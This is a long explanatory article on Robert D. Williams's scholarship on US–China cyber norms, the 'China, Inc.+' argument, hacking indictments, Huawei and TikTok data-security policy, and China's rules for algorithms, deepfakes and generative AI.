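# Robert D. Williams on US–China dialogue and Chinese law for AI governance

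## Robert D. Williams and his account of the Chinese party-state and its companies

Robert D. Williams is a lawyer who writes about Chinese law, technology and US–China relations, and has spent most of his career at Yale Law School. He received his law degree from Harvard in 2010 and, in *Robert Williams’ Tribute to Professor William P. Alford*, recalls enrolling there largely because he wanted to study international law and China's role in the world. According to his curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Robert D. Williams* (2018), he then clerked at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and for a federal appeals judge, worked at a law firm for about a year, and became a fellow at Yale's China Center in 2012. He became the center's executive director in 2015. In 2018 he also became a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a contributing editor at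 Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Project Syndicate's *Robert Williams* gives all three affiliations beside a December 2021 commentary. By January 2026 his name was missing from Brookings' *Experts*, the list for its China center, and it is unconfirmed whether he still runs the Yale center.

Paul Gewirtz, a constitutional lawyer, founded that center in 1999 as the China Law Center, soon after running a program of US–China legal cooperation for President Clinton. It is now the Paul Tsai China Center. According to Brookings' *Paul Gewirtz*, it does research and teaching and runs joint projects with Chinese counterparts on legal reform and on US–China relations. Williams has worked on both kinds of project. Coursalytics' *Robert Williams*, a copy of his Brookings biography, lists work on Chinese courts, food and drug safety and alternatives to prison, and unofficial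 talks on cybersecurity, the South China Sea and investment. The center has since held unofficial talks on AI too.

Diplomats and scholars classify these talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track I, is between governments. In Track II, experts and former officials from the two countries meet unofficially. In Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts but take part unofficially. The term "party-state" refers to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government together, since the Party directs the government. Much of Williams's writing about Chinese companies depends on this concept. It matters for AI because a promise between the two governments about AI would raise the question of whether it also applied to the companies that build the systems.

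### From "China, Inc." to "China, Inc.+"

In a February 2018 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms*, Williams asked what China's leaders thought they were promising when they agreed not to steal business secrets to benefit their companies. He found no good answer and attributed the difficulty to two features of the Chinese system.

He borrowed most of the name. Ted Fishman had used "China, Inc." as a book title in 2006, and Wu (2016), in *The “China, Inc.” Challenge to Global Trade Governance*, applied it to trade law. The World Trade Organization had ruled on more than forty disputes between China and other powerful economies within a decade, and many people took that as a sign of health. Wu thought it hid a danger: nobody had designed the organization's rules for an economy in which the state, the Party and both public and private firms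 interlock. Williams carried this over to computer hacking and added the plus sign, which stands for China's very wide official idea of national security. (It also alludes to "Internet Plus", a Chinese government program for spreading digital technology through industry.)

Williams's main point about the first feature is that the usual split between state-owned and private firms "simply does not hold" in China. He treats this as more basic than state ownership, which is common in many countries. The Party's Central Organization Department can move people between state and private jobs. Any organization with more than three Party members, including a foreign firm, must set up a Party committee. Regulators call private managers in for "interviews" when they want a firm to follow a policy, and the state pays large subsidies to favored private companies as well as to its own. Williams cites a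 finding by the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng that at 95 of the top 100 private firms and eight of the top ten internet firms, the founder or controlling person belonged, or had once belonged, to a central or local party-state organization.

For the second feature, Williams turns to China's National Security Law, adopted on July 1, 2015. Article 2 defines national security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territory, people's welfare, lasting economic and social growth, and "other major national interests". Article 3 makes economic security the foundation and includes cultural and social security. Article 4 requires adherence to the Party's leadership. President Xi Jinping had already listed eleven fields of national security in April 2014, including ecology and natural resources, so Williams treats the law as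 a consolidation of existing policy. He adds that China's constitution puts only weak limits on officials' discretion and that courts cannot enforce them. He concludes that virtually anything the Party considers a national interest "qualifies in principle as a national security objective". The qualifier "in principle" matters because the range of objectives officials can claim doesn't establish what they were pursuing in a given case.

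Williams's argument in the essay does not use the National Intelligence Law of 2017, the statute that later became most prominent in American arguments about Chinese firms. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law. That duty would have helped his case, since it applies regardless of who owns the firm.

The two features combine in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for defense. One result is the cyber militia, a unit of technical staff inside a business or university that answers in some way to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mikk Raud, in a study for NATO's cyber defense center, put the militias' total membership above eight million, but Williams concedes that concrete evidence of what they do is scarce.

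### The 2015 pledge, term by term

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise is not legally binding. The G20 countries endorsed the same formula that November, and Washington and Beijing reaffirmed it in October 2017. It forbids little, since governments may still spy on each other and on companies for security reasons. The American position, as former intelligence director James Clapper put it, is that the United States does not steal foreign firms' secrets to make its own firms more competitive or profitable. Judging whether a government has broken the promise therefore requires distinguishing theft for commercial gain from theft for security, and theft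 by a government from theft by someone else.

The pledge's words "knowingly support" apply to each "government", and in China that word leaves out the Party. Williams thinks the pledge must surely still cover the army, which formally belongs to the Party. He is much less sure about a state-owned company, or a private one with a Party committee inside it, because it is unclear whether the committee's knowledge of a hack would count as the government's. International law gives him little help. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by experts whom NATO's cyber defense center convened, a state is responsible for a private group's operation only if it has "effective control" of it, meaning that the state determines how the operation runs and can also call it off. General encouragement is not enough, and neither is supplying the malware. Two specialists,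 Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, have answered that a victim needs only clear evidence, which is less than certainty. That is a fair reply when soldiers do the hacking, but it helps less with Williams's question of whose control would count as the state's.

The 2015 law treats economic development as part of national security. If Chinese leaders believe that stolen designs will speed up industrial development, an official could therefore give the designs to a company and describe the purpose, even sincerely, as security. On that reading, the official has no forbidden intent.

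The American view separates a firm's competitive advantage from the state's interest. But when a state subsidizes a national champion to reach a policy goal, the firm's gain is the means to that goal. A hacking case in the essay shows how close commercial gain and state interest can be. The Dutch security company Fox-IT followed a group it called Mofang, whose targets included US federal agencies and a Malaysian consortium overseeing investment in an area where China's national oil company hoped to build a pipeline. Fox-IT judged the group to be "probably government-affiliated", but had no decisive evidence.

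*Commercial sectors.* Military-civil fusion makes it hard to say which industries are commercial. American prosecutors seem to have recognized this problem in November 2017, when they unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning equipment. Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage*, note the prosecutors' statement that the targeted Trimble technology "had no military applications". (Jack Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor and a co-founder of Lawfare.) Boyusec called itself private, but several analysts had tied it to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Some of the alleged hacking came after the pledge. Goldsmith and Williams concluded that China was either breaking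 the pledge or exploiting its ambiguities, and they doubted that the two governments had ever agreed on what it meant.

A hypothetical case shows how the terms interact. A private security firm in a Chinese city has a contract with a provincial office of the Ministry of State Security to "collect information on foreign semiconductors". Its staff break into an American company and copy a processor design. The office passes the files to a research institute, and two years later a state-owned chipmaker sells a very similar processor, mostly to phone manufacturers but also in small numbers to a navy supplier.

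Washington would call this a plain breach of the pledge. Beijing would presumably deny the facts, but even if it admitted them, it could contest each term. It could argue that the office did not control the particular operation because it never named a target. It could also argue that the office wanted a secure domestic supply of chips, which is a security aim under Chinese law, and that although the chipmaker gained customers, the state owns it and the navy needed the part. These answers are plausible enough that an outsider with only the technical traces of the break-in could not refute them. A single document would change that, such as a message sent before the theft in which the chipmaker's engineers tell the office which files they need to catch up with a rival. The pledge therefore still has meaning, but showing a breach requires proof of purpose, which victims of hacking rarely have.

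Some of the trouble comes from the United States. Williams notes that President Trump declared in November 2017 that economic security "IS national security". He also notes that some scholars expect the distinction behind the pledge to wear away in the United States as well.

### Remedies, indictments and the replies

Williams ends the essay by advising American officials to stop sorting hacks into state and non-state and instead place them on a "spectrum of national responsibility", an idea Jason Healey put forward in 2011. To do this, they would need people who understand what the Party does inside particular Chinese institutions. He also advises them to use the US–China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, a Track I forum that first met in October 2017, to ask Chinese officials where they think the limits lie. They should expect questions about America's limits in return, since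 no country will accept boundaries while the United States keeps its own position vague. The proposal's weakness is that a government that benefits from ambiguity has little reason to answer frankly. Williams accepts that talks cannot replace deterrence, and he recommends sending clear public signals through more indictments like the Boyusec one and possibly sanctions on the Chinese entities responsible.

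Williams was hopeful about indictments only briefly. In 2018 the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a twelve-year hacking campaign. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) responded in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, calling the policy "a magnificent failure", at least on the public record and by its own stated aims. They argue that an indicted hacker who stays in China loses foreign travel and perhaps some reputation, while the stolen material is worth billions of dollars. Many observers had credited the first indictment, of five army officers in 2014, with producing the pledge and a drop in thefts. Goldsmith and Williams think it more likely that thefts dropped because Chinese hackers learned to cover their tracks and Xi's anti-corruption drive stopped officials and soldiers from hacking on the side. They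 also think public charges can do harm, because a country that keeps announcing its losses without punishing anyone looks defenseless.

They did not find an easy substitute either. The Treasury had been able to sanction foreign hackers since April 2015 but had not used that power against China over commercial theft, apparently for fear of retaliation against American firms there and of upsetting trade talks. Tariffs hit harder, but they addressed so many other grievances that the message about hacking got lost. It is also hard to imagine that a more explicit promise from Xi would hold if his promise of 2015 did not.

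Two replies appeared in Lawfare. Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What’s the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, counted 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2013, covering both hacking and online influence operations. They argued that deterrence is the wrong test because charges also publicly establish who did what, disrupt the groups named, prepare the way for sanctions, give victims some redress and put on record what the United States considers unacceptable. They mostly agreed with Goldsmith and Williams that the charges have too few consequences for foreign governments to make them stop.

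Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, presents evidence that is harder to reconcile with the view that the indictments failed. Citing the security firm CrowdStrike, he reports that three Chinese groups, known as APT1, APT3 and APT10, stopped operating in their original form after criminal charges exposed their methods, and that Chinese groups respond to indictments more than Russian, Iranian or North Korean ones do. The charges therefore did set China back, but how far is uncertain, because a group that re-forms under better cover looks to outsiders like one that has quit. Bund himself claims only that the charges, at a minimum, slowed the pace of hacking. He also concedes that the first indictment led at best to a temporary pause, after which the hacking resumed under the Ministry of State Security.

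Williams returned to the subject alone in February 2020, when the Justice Department charged four Chinese soldiers with stealing data on 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting agency Equifax. *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* repeats the earlier verdict on deterrence but discusses the other purposes of indictments at greater length, including providing a legal basis for American operations inside Chinese networks. Williams also doubts that the theft broke the 2015 pledge, because personal records on that scale have intelligence value and the United States has never promised not to collect such data.

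### How far the Party's control reaches

One objection to China, Inc.+ is that Chinese companies have their own interests, such as profit, foreign customers and freedom from officials, and that outsiders exaggerate the Party's grip on them. A good deal of Williams's own material supports this objection. He quotes a description of the political system as "neither monolithic nor rigidly hierarchical". He also relies on a 2016 study by the security company FireEye of 72 hacking groups with apparent links to China. FireEye found that they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubted that the government consistently directed or supported them. If Xi's campaign against freelance hacking did reduce the number of thefts, as Williams and Goldsmith suggest, some of the earlier theft was unauthorized. The figure of 95 firms in 100 is also ambiguous. A founder may join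 an official body because the Party wants someone inside the company, or because the founder wants protection and contracts.

The essay's case studies cover twelve hacking operations, and Williams says that in eight of them no public evidence decisively tied the intruders to the Chinese state. The cases are therefore poor evidence that the state controls the intruders, but much better evidence that outsiders cannot see who does, which is closer to what he set out to prove. In *Cyberspace Norms and U.S.-China Relations*, a summary for Lawfare, Williams (2018) says that even if investigators traced every intrusion to its source, they might still be unable to establish how that source was related to "the state".

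The objection therefore defeats the strong claim that every Chinese company is an arm of the Party, but not the weaker claim that nobody abroad can rule this out for a particular company on a particular day. The weaker claim is better supported, but it offers no way to rank firms by risk or estimate how often the Party uses its influence. A policy that treated all Chinese companies alike would need the strong claim, which Williams does not seem to hold. In *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, Williams (2020) writes that American worries about companies such as these two are "multidimensional" and can scarcely be described as a set of discrete national security risks.

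## Data security, Huawei and TikTok in US–China technology competition

Williams wrote *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* in October 2020 for a University of Pennsylvania project on US–China relations, while the Trump administration was trying to push both companies out of the American market. Huawei makes equipment for mobile networks, and TikTok is a video app that then belonged to the Beijing company ByteDance. Williams separates the risks of a technology, whoever makes it, from the risks that come from China's system of government. Much of his advice follows from the point that banning a Chinese company leaves the technological risks unchanged.

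### The omni-use problem

Officials usually call a technology with both civilian and military applications "dual-use". Williams writes of an "omni-use problem"; a 2019 report by the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, also uses the term "omni-use". An omni-use technology is so widespread, and so many other products depend on it, that nobody can cleanly separate its economic uses from its military ones.

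One of his examples is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Earlier networks passed traffic through central hardware, where an operator could inspect it. A 5G network routes traffic through software spread across many sites, which removes those inspection points, and billions of connected devices give attackers more ways in. Specialists disagree about how far 5G removes the distinction between a network's core, which handles switching and authentication, and its edge, where phones connect. A government could safely allow Huawei equipment at the edge only if that distinction remains. Armies and intelligence services also share the network with ordinary customers. Once an economy runs its cars, power grids and hospitals over 5G, a network failure is itself a security problem.

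Williams likens AI to electricity. The computer vision that supports a social network or a factory can also pick out military targets in drone footage. AI systems also have weaknesses. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to a system's training data so that it learns to make mistakes. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained system misclassify it. Williams argues that these flaws become national security risks once AI helps defend government computers, choose targets or run command systems.

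The concept gives officials no obvious limit. Williams had encountered this problem two years earlier, when Congress was preparing a bill to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, and to extend export controls to "emerging and foundational technologies". In *The Innovation-Security Conundrum in U.S.-China Relations*, Williams (2018) welcomed the bill but asked how anyone could judge whether an early-stage technology, in the draft's wording, "could be essential" to national security, and whether everything related to AI would be off-limits to Chinese investors. Restrictions also deprive the United States of capital, talent and data. That November, in Lawfare's *In the Balance*, he defined the conundrum as how to protect sensitive technologies without damaging the economy that produces them.

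Williams noticed a problem for American diplomacy. If AI matters as much to security as Washington believes, China's leaders have strong reason to subsidize and acquire it more aggressively, which is what Washington wants them to stop doing.

### How data became a security matter

Williams connects the omni-use problem to data security because 5G networks carry data and AI systems learn from it. He cites four thefts that investigators or prosecutors linked to Chinese hackers. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's security-clearance files, lost records on 22 million people. The health insurer Anthem lost data on nearly 80 million customers, the hotel group Marriott on 500 million guests, and Equifax on 147 million Americans. An intelligence service could combine such records to find officials with debts or secrets and blackmail them. Attorney General William Barr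 said the Equifax data could also help China develop AI.

Williams concludes that for American officials, data security has become "synonymous with national security". He calls this a striking shift that arguably brings the United States closer to a view long held in Beijing. He also cautions that AI development takes much more than data, including skilled people, computing infrastructure and investors.

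The four thefts are good evidence that Beijing wants Americans' personal data, but much weaker evidence for excluding Chinese companies. The hackers broke into an American government agency and three American companies, none of them Chinese-owned.

CFIUS had nevertheless begun to treat foreign ownership as a data risk. In January 2018 it blocked the Chinese firm Ant Financial from buying MoneyGram, a payments company, and it later ordered a Chinese gaming company to sell the dating app Grindr. Williams said in the Washington Examiner article *TikTok scrutiny shows heightened government focus on private data and national security* that the two cases "may be instructive for TikTok".

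### Four sources of distrust, and Huawei

Williams traces American distrust of Chinese technology companies to four features of China's system, one of which is its leaders' stated goals. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 came with targets for Chinese firms' share of domestic and foreign markets, which foreign businesses read as a plan to displace them. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030.

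Williams sorts China's economic practices more carefully than most American officials did. He treats commercial hacking as plainly hostile, citing an estimate that Chinese theft of American intellectual property costs at least $225 billion a year. He considers hiring foreign experts and investing in young companies abroad ordinary competition. He puts two practices in between: subsidies, which the economist Nicholas Lardy estimated at more than 3 percent of China's annual output, and rules that make foreign firms hand over technology in exchange for market access.

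The third source is the weakness of legal checks on the party-state, because of which a Chinese company that wanted to be independent could not prove that it was. Williams grants that American politicians exaggerate the Party's control of companies, but he can't imagine a Chinese firm refusing its government as Apple did in 2016, when it would not help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

The fourth concern is human rights. Chinese technology supports mass surveillance and detention in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, and Chinese firms also sell surveillance equipment abroad. In addition, a social media company that must censor in China might apply the same rules to users in the United States, whether or not Beijing intends it.

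All four apply to Huawei. The most basic charge is that Huawei could not refuse if Beijing asked it to use its foreign networks for spying or sabotage. The evidence about its actual conduct is more mixed. A British watchdog found persistent flaws in its software in 2019, although Williams notes that few if any of its competitors had faced the same scrutiny. American prosecutors charged it with conspiring to steal trade secrets from six companies. The *Wall Street Journal* counted up to $75 billion in state support, which helped Huawei undercut rivals' prices by about 30 percent. Australian researchers reported that it worked directly with the police in Xinjiang.

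These charges call for different responses. Subsidies might justify a tariff, and work for the Xinjiang police might justify sanctions, but neither makes Huawei's base stations easier to hack. A ban on security grounds has to rest on Beijing's power over Huawei and the quality of the company's engineering. Williams considers Huawei an unusual case because it helps build critical infrastructure. He also insists that the risks of 5G extend well beyond one supplier.

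### What Washington alleged about TikTok

On August 6, 2020, President Trump prohibited certain transactions with ByteDance. Eight days later, after a CFIUS review, he gave the company 90 days to sell TikTok. A federal judge halted the ban on downloads in September, and a proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart was still awaiting approval when Williams wrote.

Trump's order said that TikTok's data might let China track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies. Williams calls concern about Beijing's access to Americans' data "altogether legitimate" but is less sure that it justifies a ban. Experts he cites doubted that TikTok's data had much intelligence value, and many apps from other countries collected similar information. *TikTok and US national security*, a later study by the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, argued that the data would help spies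 only if it came from people closely connected with national security work. The Commerce Department also called TikTok "an active participant" in China's military-civil fusion policy but, Williams points out, gave no details.

He takes the censorship allegation more seriously, mainly for what it could imply about data security. If TikTok removed videos to please Beijing, that would be evidence that Beijing could direct the company and might also be able to get data from it. The known facts only partly support the allegation. According to leaked guidelines, TikTok at one point told moderators to censor videos that mentioned Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence or the banned religious group Falun Gong. But a former moderator told the *New York Times* that American managers wanted all political videos hidden, whatever country they concerned. The managers may simply have wanted to keep the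 app cheerful, and IGP concluded that market forces governed TikTok's content rules. Williams says that the extent of the censorship is "hotly contested".

The order also mentioned disinformation. On this point Williams mostly asks questions, such as when foreign influence becomes interference, and whether an open society should respond by closing a channel that its own citizens use to speak. He adds a charge that the order left out, made by Australian researchers, that ByteDance worked with police in Xinjiang and spread official propaganda about the region. He wants more research on that charge before drawing a conclusion.

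The public evidence had not improved much by the time Congress acted in 2024. In a policy note for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, Stanley (2025) examined the House committee report behind the law and found no proven case of TikTok harming Americans or of China using it to manipulate them. The case for forcing a sale therefore rested on what Beijing could do, as it had in 2020. The risk may still have been real, since successful spying leaves little public trace.

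### Rules for every company

Williams concludes that the United States should not try to beat China "at its own game" by banning companies and censoring apps. American officials had complained for years that China blocked Google, Facebook and YouTube on vague security grounds, and a TikTok ban would weaken that complaint. Such bans could also hurt American business, as he shows with Trump's parallel order against WeChat, a messaging app that foreign companies need to operate in China.

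He had made a similar argument about steel. In February 2018 the Commerce Department found that imports of steel and aluminum threatened national security. Williams (2018), in *The Commerce Department's Self-Defeating Conception of National Security*, cited figures showing that defense used 3 percent of American-made steel and that China supplied 2 percent of steel imports. Meanwhile, American negotiators were urging China to separate economic interests from national security. Williams warned of a "reciprocity of hypocrisy", in which each government could justify its protectionism by pointing to the other's.

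Williams raises the objection that this comparison equates a vague Chinese pretext with an openly reasoned American measure. He replies that Chinese officials planning retaliation won't care about the difference. He is probably right about the officials, but there is little reason to think that American restraint alone would open the Chinese market. China had blocked American platforms for years while Chinese apps operated freely in the United States.

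His alternative in the 2020 paper has five parts. The main one is a federal privacy law that sets the same standards for every company handling Americans' data, enforced by regulators and private lawsuits. He would add a digital trade agreement with allies, to encourage China to raise its own standards in order to gain access to their markets. Companies that assemble software or devices would become liable for damage from known flaws they failed to patch. Hackers would face disruption of their operations and joint sanctions from several countries, since he had already judged indictments a failure. Finally, a committee modeled on CFIUS would assess the side effects of export controls, visa rules and subsidies before the government adopted them.

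A month later, Williams published a shorter version as a chapter in *The Future of US Policy Toward China* (Hass, McElveen and Williams 2020), a collection of advice for the next administration from scholars at Brookings and the Yale center. He helped edit the volume and write its foreword, which says that each chapter reflects only its author's views. His chapter merges software liability into the privacy proposal and adds a proposal on international law in its place. He names interests that China and the United States share, including keeping cyber and autonomous weapons away from criminals and terrorists, and learning what the other side means by "human control" over such weapons.

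Williams's most unusual proposal, also in this chapter, is that Washington might stop sponsoring software that helps Chinese citizens get around their government's internet censorship. In return, China would end state-sponsored theft of intellectual property and its disinformation and censorship in the American market. The bargain would leave Chinese internet users with less help getting around censorship. Washington would also struggle to check whether Beijing was complying, because it is hard to prove who ordered a hack.

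### When Beijing can compel the owner

The obvious objection to relying on a privacy law is that it binds the company but not the Chinese state. Suppose ByteDance followed every American rule on collecting and storing data, and the Ministry of State Security then ordered the company's engineers in Beijing to copy the records of some American users. The privacy law would forbid the transfer, but by Williams's own account of China, the company could not refuse the order. American regulators might learn of the transfer years later, if at all, and could then impose a fine.

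China's laws combine strong privacy rules with state access to data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for handling personal data and allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, noted that the law's 2020 draft allowed China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it over data, and the final law kept that clause. No commentary by Williams on either law was found.

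Williams's answer to the objection is CFIUS. In *To enhance data security, federal privacy legislation is just a start*, a Brookings article written after the November 2020 election, he says CFIUS can provide an "effective, tailored mechanism" where general privacy law fails to address a specific risk. It can examine one company and set conditions, such as requiring an American partner to store the data. Williams saw that such conditions raise hard questions, such as who would hold the encryption keys if Oracle hosted TikTok's American data, and when law enforcement could access the data.

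However, CFIUS reviews only investments and acquisitions. It could review TikTok because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, an app with many American users, in 2017. CFIUS may have nothing to review if a Chinese company builds an app itself and offers it for download. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose model drew wide attention in early 2025, is an example. Members of Congress soon discussed a ban, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

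The government also tried something close to his narrow approach. President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021, and CSIS's *U.S. Digital Privacy Troubles Do Not Start or End with TikTok* describes the negotiations that followed over whether the app could stay under stricter data security. ByteDance submitted a detailed draft agreement in 2022, but the administration rejected it as inadequate, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. This is the best evidence against Williams's answer, at least for a company as large and complex as TikTok. CFIUS conditions may still work in simpler cases, and the committee could always force a sale, as it did with Grindr.

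### The forced sale and the new data rules

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The justices relied on the danger that China could obtain users' data and did not need the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what users see. They also gave weight to the government's prediction of harm and did not require a proven case. Three days later, as Harrell (2025) recounts in a Carnegie Endowment report, President Trump began his second term by seeking to delay enforcement so he could arrange a sale.

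The sale closed in January 2026. According to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026), control of the American business passed to a group of investors that includes Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled. In July the Justice Department advised that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied, and the White House lifted it in August. Mike Masnick (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the device law covers successors to TikTok from any entity "owned by" ByteDance and that users still have the same app. Whether the sale made Americans' data safer depends more on who can access the data than on the size of ByteDance's stake. Williams raised the question of access about Oracle in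 2020, and his article from that winter is his latest known comment on TikTok.

Washington has also begun to regulate the data itself. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China and five other countries access to large sets of sensitive data. The threshold is more than 100 people for genetic data and more than 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule also applies to American companies, including data brokers, which could previously sell such records to Chinese buyers. *TikTok* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), had warned that focusing on one app would leave wider weaknesses of this sort in place. The rule is therefore closer to Williams's advice than the TikTok law is, although it singles out countries and he wanted standards that ignore nationality.

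US policy has mostly moved away from Williams's recommendations. CNAS describes a broad trend toward bans, with measures against Chinese connected cars and work on similar limits for drones. Congress had still not passed the federal privacy law central to his program when the Supreme Court took up the TikTok case. Brookie, Hahn and colleagues at the Atlantic Council gathered experts for the occasion, one of whom judged existing American privacy laws "not up to the task". Comprehensive privacy bills had stalled in Congress in 2022 and 2024, and it is unconfirmed whether one has passed since.

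## China's rules for algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI

While American privacy bills stalled, China issued three sets of binding rules for AI services in under two years, covering recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023). Williams does not appear to have commented publicly on any of them. His Yale colleague Jeremy Daum has analyzed them, as have the law professor Angela Zhang and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

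The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is controlling online content, is responsible for all three sets of rules. It is also a Party office, serving the Party's cyberspace commission under another name. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes how the CAC writes a draft, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then gets those ministries to co-sign the final text so that they will help enforce it.

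### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 provisions cover online services in mainland China that use algorithms to personalize a feed, rank search results, generate content or assign work. Sheehan traces them to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps for using algorithms to decide what people read. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities. They may not design algorithms that addict users or make them overspend.

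The draft came to cover other concerns as it moved through the bureaucracy. In The China Project's podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, gave the example of a delivery driver who runs several red lights and arrives in 15 minutes. The algorithm then sets the same time for the next driver. After journalists and academics documented such conditions, regulators added protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. They also limited price discrimination. Users gained the right to turn off personalized recommendations, delete the tags a company uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

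The provisions also created the algorithm registry, which the later rules reuse. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file within ten working days of launch. It must describe how it trained and deployed the algorithm, name the datasets and attach its own security assessment. The CAC then has thirty working days to register a complete filing, and it publishes a shortened version of the filing. When the first list came out in August 2022, Schaefer told Fortune (*China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, 2022) that she knew of no other country with such a list.

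It is less clear how much the regulators learn from the filings. Some companies had to make more than five for a single app, and at early meetings CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors. The fines are small. The 2021 draft set a maximum of 30,000 yuan, which DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* connected to an old limit on penalties under ministry-level rules. The final text raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. Removal from app stores is a much greater threat to a large platform. App stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao in 2018, before these rules existed.

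### Synthetic media

The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for text, images, sound or video that algorithms generate or alter. The technology company Tencent had promoted the term as a more neutral alternative to "deepfakes". The rules apply to companies that offer such tools, firms that supply the technology and people who use it. Providers must file with the registry, check users' real identities and prompt anyone editing another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. Synthetic content must "adhere to the correct political direction" and may not include fake news. Mollman (2023), in *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*, also notes a ban on deepfakes that authorities consider harmful to national security or the economy.

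Daum distinguishes two labels that these rules require. A visible label tells viewers that a machine made the content, and is mandatory where the content might mislead them. A technical mark, which most users never see, lets investigators trace a file to the tool that produced it. Nobody may remove or hide the labels, but Daum wondered whether someone who reposts a text without knowing it once carried a label would be liable. Schaefer pointed out that a label on a chatbot's screen is lost when a user copies the answer elsewhere.

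### Generative AI, from draft to final text

The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules' definition of deep synthesis covered chatbots, but the CAC had written them mainly with deepfakes in mind. Providers had to keep training data secure and follow personal information law when using it, but the rules set no standard for its accuracy. They were also poorly suited to models that can do many tasks. In April 2023 the CAC therefore published a draft on generative AI, which Daum and Schaefer both called unworkable. It made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody can do for text collected from millions of websites. Daum added that truth is not a clear standard for such data, since a faithful reproduction of a famous painting of a unicorn is accurate although unicorns don't exist.

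Schaefer expected that companies would push back and that the final version would show where they had succeeded. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text that July, with substantial concessions.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures, in force August 15, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
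| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| After illegal output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, and report it |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services able to shape public opinion |
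| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No fine of their own; other laws apply |

Generative AI output must still reflect "core socialist values" and may not call for the overthrow of the state, promote separatism, harm the country's image, or spread ethnic hatred, pornography or false and harmful information. The provider is liable as the producer of the content its model generates. Users can complain, and can ask a provider to show, correct or delete their personal information.

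A problem Daum found in the copyright clause also remained. The clause forbids training that infringes intellectual property, but it is unsettled whether training on a copyrighted work without permission is infringement.

### Later rules and a missing law

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 address part of Schaefer's objection by giving duties to the platforms where content spreads. Providers must add visible labels and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms check the metadata and, if they find the hidden label, mark the post as AI-generated. If they don't find one, but the user declares the content synthetic or the platform's own software detects signs of AI, they add a more tentative warning. Hidden labels work better for images and video than for text, because a copied paragraph carries no metadata.

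In April 2026 China issued measures on human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over when a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It is unconfirmed how much of this the final text kept.

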